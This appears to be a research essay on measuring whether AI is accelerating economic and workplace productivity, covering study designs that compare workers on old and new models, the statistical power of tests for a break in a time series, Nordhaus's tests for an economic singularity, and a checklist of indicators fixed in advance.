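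Carollo and colleagues report that by mid-2026 companies producing AI models accounted for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output. Comparing AI revenue over time is difficult because the same money often passes through several AI companies. When an app maker pays Anthropic, which pays a cloud provider, adding up all three revenues counts some of the money more than once. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that global revenue from AI software and services, without this double counting, was $72 billion in 2025. Sales of AI chips were about $180 billion, two and a half times as much, so companies were still investing far more in AI than customers were paying for it.

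### The price of computing power

A rising price for computing power could be another sign of fast AI progress. According to Todd, a chip's rent should move towards the value of the work AI can do on it. An H100, a widely used AI chip, cost around $2 an hour to rent in spring 2026. He estimates that one H100 can run about ten AI workers at GPT-5's level. If these AI workers could fully replace office staff who earn $50 an hour, companies would pay far more for the chip.

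The price of computing power had been falling by about 30 percent a year. Then it rose by 30 percent in four months, a pace that would more than double the price in a year. Todd was unsure whether the rise was a temporary result of demand for products such as Claude Code or the start of a trend.

More people using the same models would also push up rents, and so would supply problems. Soto and colleagues describe high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, as an increasingly serious constraint. Two South Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the broader class of memory chip. Carollo and colleagues found that memory prices rose as data centre construction boomed. Some of the rise in the cost of computing may therefore come from a shortage of parts.

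## The data that would confirm or refute an acceleration

An employer can hold the model constant by leaving some staff on an old model after a better one comes out. National statistics and AI companies' revenue don't allow this. If the employer also analyses experienced users and newcomers separately, it can distinguish between most of the rival explanations. Existing studies include parts of this comparison, but none includes all of it over several years.

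### Four groups of workers

Suppose an employer picks a model in January and keeps it running for several years. Some staff use only that model, while others always get the newest one. In each group, the employer tracks the same experienced users throughout. It also measures a different set of newcomers each year, in their third month of use. The table shows how output per worker would change from year to year if only one explanation applied.

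| Explanation | Practised users, old model | Practised users, new model | Newcomers, old model | Newcomers, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Flat | Flat, at the same level | Flat, at the same level | Flat, at the same level |
| Learning | Rises, then levels off | Same as with the old model | Flat, at a lower level | Flat, at a lower level |
| Changed counting | Count rises, graded work doesn't | Same | Same | Same |
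| Steady capability growth | Flat | Rises by the same percentage each year | Flat | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Accelerating capability, with or without a feedback loop | Flat | Rises by a larger percentage each year | Flat | Rises by a larger percentage each year |

Under pure diffusion, total output rises only because more people join the groups. The table has no separate row for a feedback loop because workers' output can't show why the models improved, which takes data from inside AI companies.

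Real workplaces mix these explanations, and subtracting one group's result from another's separates them. Suppose one year's results, in log points above the same work without AI, look like this:

| | Old model | New model | Gain from the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised users | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Newcomers | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gain from practice | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Practised users are 1.16 times as productive with the new model as with the old one, and newcomers are 1.11 times as productive. The extra 0.05 appears only when a practised user gets the new model, so it can't be attributed to the model or to practice alone. To look for acceleration, the employer repeats the comparison with the next year's model. Another gain of 0.15 for practised users would mean that capability is growing steadily on this work, while a gain of 0.25 would mean that it is growing faster.

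This works because two equally experienced people can use different models in the same month, which doesn't happen when everyone upgrades together. To measure the effect of practice as well, the employer has to randomize when each person starts using AI, so that early adopters don't differ systematically from late ones.

Practised users may not gain more from an upgrade, as they do in this example. Jahani and colleagues set out a simple theory in which the less skilled gain more. After putting in as much effort as is worthwhile, a user gets work of quality

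*Q* = 1 − *k* / (*θ* × *s*)

where *θ* is the model's capability, *s* is the user's skill and *k* is the cost of effort. Let *k* be 0.05 and let *θ* double from 0.2 to 0.4. A user with a skill of 1 goes from 0.75 to 0.875, and a user with half that skill goes from 0.50 to 0.75. Part of the reason is that quality can't exceed 1, so skilled users have less room to improve. An employer that tried new models only on its experts could therefore underestimate them.

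### After everyone has adopted

Even without the four groups, the explanations lead to different forecasts once adoption is complete. In story A, where only the adoption rate changes, growth falls to 5.5, 2.4 and 1.0 percent in the three periods after the table ends. Gains from practice also fade, because there are no more newcomers and long-time users have less left to learn, though a very different model may restart some of that learning. Growth caused by changes in the counting rules ends when the rules stop changing.

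Once adoption has levelled off, steady capability growth would keep output growing at a roughly constant rate, or more slowly if the parts of the job that AI doesn't speed up become the bottleneck. Only accelerating capability would keep the growth rate itself rising for years afterwards.

The adoption rate alone is a poor guide to when diffusion is complete. Almost everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, yet output tokens per person were still multiplying in the first half of 2026. Diffusion is complete only when the share of work hours that involve AI and the number of agents each person runs have also levelled off.

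### Ways to create the groups

**Random or staggered access.** When a new model comes out, an employer can give it to a randomly chosen half of the staff at once and to the rest three months later. Both halves have the same experience on average, and a deadline or reorganisation affects both. Nobody has to work without AI or wait long for the new model, so fewer people should refuse to take part than in METR's second trial.

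The two halves can still affect each other. Engineers with the new model may help colleagues on the old one, which hides part of the gain, or give them so much code to review that their own work slows, which exaggerates it. Randomly assigning whole teams reduces this problem but leaves fewer units to compare, since 400 engineers in teams of eight make only 50 teams. Three months may also be too short for people to learn to give the model harder work.

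Jahani and colleagues found an easy way to measure this adjustment. They ran prompts written for the old model on the new one. Their image models had no memory of earlier attempts, so each prompt could be rerun on its own. They also generated ten images per prompt and averaged the scores, because the same prompt gives a different image each time. Rerunning prompts works less well with coding agents, because what a user types next depends on what the agent has just done.

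**Logs of which model each person used** would let researchers study employers that never ran an experiment. They are most useful when something outside the users' control forces a switch, as when Fable 5 disappeared for 19 days. Otherwise, people decide when to switch, and they may save the better model for their hardest jobs, which makes it look slower than it is. He and colleagues, whose test with a fake model release failed, doubt that such logs would have solved their problem.

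**A group that stays on the old model** would show most directly what practice does while the model stays the same, but it would also be the hardest group to keep together. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Staff on a year-old model would have a milder version of the same complaint, and those with the most to gain from an upgrade would be the most likely to drop out.

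Assigning people, rather than individual tasks, to one model or the other gives them less reason to hold tasks back. But this design gives less precise results, and METR expects it to deter more people from joining. Another problem is that AI companies withdraw old models. An employer can avoid this by using a model it can download and run itself, but it would also have to freeze the scaffold, the software around the model. Otherwise, gains from better software would look like gains from practice.

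If different people redo a fixed set of tasks with each new model, the mix of work can't change, and graders can score quality on one scale. A common scale matters because some of METR's developers wrote more tests or documentation for a task under one condition than under the other, so their finished tasks were not always comparable.

A test for acceleration must also specify the unit of measurement. In Merali's second experiment, participants' total earnings, including bonuses for quality, rose by about $0.037 a minute for each month of model progress. A constant dollar increase is a shrinking percentage of rising earnings, so the same data could show steady growth in dollars but slowing growth as a percentage.

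To keep the tasks current, researchers can replace a quarter of them at each release and have people do both the old and the new tasks with both models, much as statisticians link one year's price index to the next. The choice of replacements affects the trend, so researchers should draw them at random from a list they made at the start.

**A stable panel of workers** follows the same people over time, so hiring and departures don't change the average gain from AI. But everyone in the panel gains experience at the same time, so separating the effect of practice from that of better models also requires the other designs. And if people who get little out of AI stop responding, the average rises even if nobody is gaining more.

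All five designs depend on a measure of output, which can become unreliable once managers reward it. At the company with a target for pull requests, He and colleagues therefore also checked measures that were not targets. In the two weeks after an AI-made pull request merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. An employer that wants usable data should choose at least one such measure in advance and keep it out of pay and promotion decisions.

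### How many months of data it takes

An acceleration shows up as a change in the slope of log output. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, use the standard equation for a series with one possible break:

log(*y*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × *t* + *β*₂ × *D* + *β*₃ × (*t* − *T*) × *D* + noise

Here *T* is the month of the break, and *D* is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The coefficient *β*₂ measures a one-time jump, and *β*₃ measures the change in the growth rate. An acceleration requires a positive *β*₃. Leaving out *β*₂ could make a jump look like faster growth.

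Suppose there are *n* months on each side of the break, and that monthly output varies around its trend by *s* log points. The standard error of one fitted slope is about √12 × *s* / *n*^1.5. The change in slope is the difference between two such slopes, so its standard error is √2 times as large:

standard error of *β*₃ ≈ 4.9 × *s* / *n*^1.5

A rise in growth from 3 to 6 percent a month shortens the doubling time from about 23 months to 12 and raises the slope by 0.0287 log points. For an employer to detect a change four times out of five, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the change must be at least 2.8 times its standard error. If *s* is 0.1, *n*^1.5 must be about 48, so the employer needs about 13 months of data before the break and 13 after it.

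The table gives the months needed on each side for other cases.

| Rise in monthly growth | Noise of 0.05 | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 3% to 4% | 17 | 27 | 43 |
| From 3% to 4.5% | 13 | 21 | 33 |
| From 3% to 6% | 8 | 13 | 21 |

A longer record from before the break helps little. With 24 months of earlier data instead of 13, the employer still has to wait about 11 months after the break, and even an unlimited record would leave a wait of more than ten. Adding workers reduces only the noise that differs between people. Noise from a holiday or product launch that affects everybody remains, unless it cancels out in a comparison between staff on old and new models.

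The same formula shows how large an acceleration the employer could refute. If the employer finds no change in slope with 13 months of data on each side, the 95 percent interval for the change runs from about −2 to +2 percentage points of monthly growth. That rules out a rise in monthly growth from 3 to 6 percent, but not one from 3 to 4.5 percent.

#### Correlated noise

The calculation assumes that each month's noise is independent of the next month's. But a big project may raise output for several months, so each new month adds less information. If the correlation between neighbouring months is *ρ*, the standard error grows by a factor of roughly √((1 + *ρ*)/(1 − *ρ*)). Turner and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.2 in 180 published series, with the middle half between 0 and 0.6. With a correlation of 0.2, the 13 months become about 15, and with 0.6, about 21.

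Analysts can correct for correlated noise, but every method in Turner and colleagues' simulations underestimated the correlation, which made the intervals too narrow. The most common test for such correlation worked well only when the series was long and the correlation was strong. Analyses of short records are therefore likely to produce more false alarms than their stated error rates suggest.

*A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* (Linden, 2025) reports similar numbers. Linden measures changes in slope in standard deviations of the noise per period. With a correlation of 0.5, a change of 0.5 took 20 periods to detect, and a change of 0.15 took 60. The rise from 3 to 6 percent is a change of 0.29 on this scale, so detecting it should take between 20 and 60 periods. Linden also found that a break is harder to detect away from the middle of the series,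 and that studies with only ten periods gave unreliable results.

#### An unknown break date

In the example, the employer knows when the break happened, perhaps because a new model arrived that month. An analyst who searches for the date, as Epoch AI did with the ECI, needs stronger evidence. Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, measured how much stronger, using American output data from 1948 to 1987. In the usual test, an *F* statistic above 3.1 counts as evidence of a break. In simulated series without a break, the threshold for the largest *F* across all possible dates had to be 10.2 to keep false alarms at 5 percent. The largest *F* in the real data was 6.14, and series without a break would produce a value at least that high more than 40 percent of the time.

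If searching for the date raises the threshold from about 2 standard errors to 3, the 13 months in the example become about 16. If there is also a correlation of 0.6, they become about 26, or more than four years of data in total. Fixing the date in advance avoids the extra months that the search requires.

American productivity in the 1990s shows how long it can take to recognize an acceleration. A statistical model that the New York Fed ran on the data available at the time would have identified the faster growth of the late 1990s within about two years, well before economists agreed on it. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), the model also needed about two years to detect the slowdown of 2005. In 2025 the model put the probability of a new high-growth period at 41 percent.

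A different model in the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), using data to the end of 2025, put the probability of a high-growth era at 57 percent based on labour productivity but only 21 percent based on total factor productivity. Investment in equipment and software raises labour productivity directly, which may explain the gap. When the San Francisco Fed cut off the data at 1997, the model's results were also inconclusive about the boom then under way, so its present uncertainty is consistent with either an early acceleration or none.

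### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus listed the statistics that should move first if an economic singularity were approaching. He used the term for a point after which improving computers make economic growth rise very sharply, and set the threshold at growth of 20 percent a year for the whole economy.

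His answer depends on how easily computers and software, which he calls information capital, can replace labour. In his model,

growth of output = *α* × (growth of *A* + *sY*/*K*) + (1 − *α*) × growth of labour

Here *A* is the efficiency of information capital, *sY*/*K* is the rate at which saving adds to the capital stock, and *α* is capital's share of income. If capital replaces labour easily (an elasticity of substitution above 1), *α* rises towards 1 as *A* improves. Slow-growing labour then matters less, and growth keeps rising because information capital also helps produce more of itself. If the elasticity is below 1, *α* falls towards 0 and slow-growing labour limits growth, however good computers become.

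Nordhaus applied six tests to American data.

| Series | What it should do before a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Exceed 1 | Close to 1, so ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rise | Peaked in the 1950s, about 1.0% a year in 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital's share of income | Rise towards 100% | Rising by about half a point a year since 2000 |
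| Capital stock relative to output | Rise faster and faster | Slowly falling since 1960 |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rise towards 100% | Rising slowly |
| Productivity growth outside information technology, in case official figures miss gains within it | Rise | No broad rise |

He also checked whether consumers were spending a growing share of their money on goods whose prices were falling fast, which would raise overall growth. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, that share tended to fall slightly.

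Two of the six tests were positive. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passed 20 percent when capital received 80 percent of income. He extended the two positive trends and found that capital's share of income would reach 80 percent around 2100, while information capital would take more than a century to reach 80 percent of the capital stock. He concluded that the singularity was not near. The published version, Nordhaus (2021), kept that view with a slightly different list of tests. According to *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, the new tests included the price of capital goods, which was falling only slowly outside computing, and wage growth, which should have been rising but was slowing.

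The projected dates are the weakest part of Nordhaus's analysis because he extended the trends at a constant pace, although his theory predicts that the pace will rise. In one of his simulations, the efficiency of capital improves by 10 percent a year from the start, but growth takes about 70 years to go off the chart. An economist applying the tests early in that simulation would have found slow trends and projected a distant date. The tests are better for checking whether an acceleration has reached the economy than for forecasting when it will.

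Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* brings the idea up to date with 12 indicators, most of which it compares with data from 1997 to 2019. It estimates how each series would vary by chance around its 2010 level. A result above the 80th percentile of that range counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one above the 95th as strong evidence. In July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral:

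- Strong: capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business assets.
- Mild: real interest rates, electricity generation, and two other measures of information capital.
- Neutral: growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use, and two measures of capital's share within particular industries.

The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. Its two strong results are not evidence of acceleration either, because both series continue an old upward trend. The method deliberately counts continuing trends by comparing new data with the 2010 level rather than with the trend extended to the present. All the measures of output and productivity growth, where an acceleration should eventually appear, were neutral.

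The lab also dropped three of Nordhaus's tests, two of them because timely data are hard to get. It dropped the third, the ratio of capital to output, because it might rise at first as firms build up equipment and later fall as each machine produces more. A series can't test the theory if a move in either direction would support it, so a checklist has to state the expected direction as well as the threshold.

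### A checklist to fix in advance

The thresholds below are judgement calls, and others would be reasonable. They are useful only if researchers publish them, along with the break date, before seeing the results.

| Series | How often | Result that would support an acceleration | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record scores on model tests, such as the ECI | Each new record | Slope over the next two years at least 1.5 times the slope since September 2024, with an interval that excludes 1 | Public |
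| Time and graded quality on fixed tasks, newest model against the one before | Each major release | Percentage gain per year rises across three comparisons in a row | Merali is building a panel |
| Output of staff on new models relative to staff on an old one | Monthly, for two years on each side of a fixed date | Growth of the gap rises by more than 2 standard errors, after allowing for correlated noise | Employers would have to create it |
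| Adoption rate and share of work hours that involve AI | Quarterly | Both flat for a year while growth in output per user keeps rising | Public surveys |
| Model, hours of use and months of experience for each user | Monthly | No threshold, but researchers need it to form the four groups | AI companies and some employers |
| Labour uplift at AI companies, from one fixed question | Quarterly | Above about 5x, roughly what Greenblatt thinks would double the pace of AI progress | AI companies, which publish parts |
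| Capability of internal models, with training compute and staff numbers | Every half-year | Growth in capability rises for four half-years while compute and staff grow no faster | AI companies |
| National labour productivity and total factor productivity | Quarterly | The San Francisco Fed's model gives at least 90 percent on both | Public |

Public data cover model test scores and national output, but AI companies and large employers own most of the evidence on what happens in between. Test scores depend on the choice of scale and tasks, so a result should hold on at least two measures. An employer could start comparing old and new models at its next upgrade by keeping some workers on the old one, but nobody can reconstruct that comparison later if everyone received the new model at once.

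Of the missing data, surveys of AI companies' staff would be the quickest to collect. Greenblatt of Redwood Research wants companies to publish the exact question and how long respondents spent answering it, and ideally to let an outside body run the same survey at every company. The wording matters because people use "productivity uplift" to mean several different quantities, and Greenblatt would rather survey people who understand the differences than a representative sample. To measure change over time, the same people would also have to answer the same question in each round.
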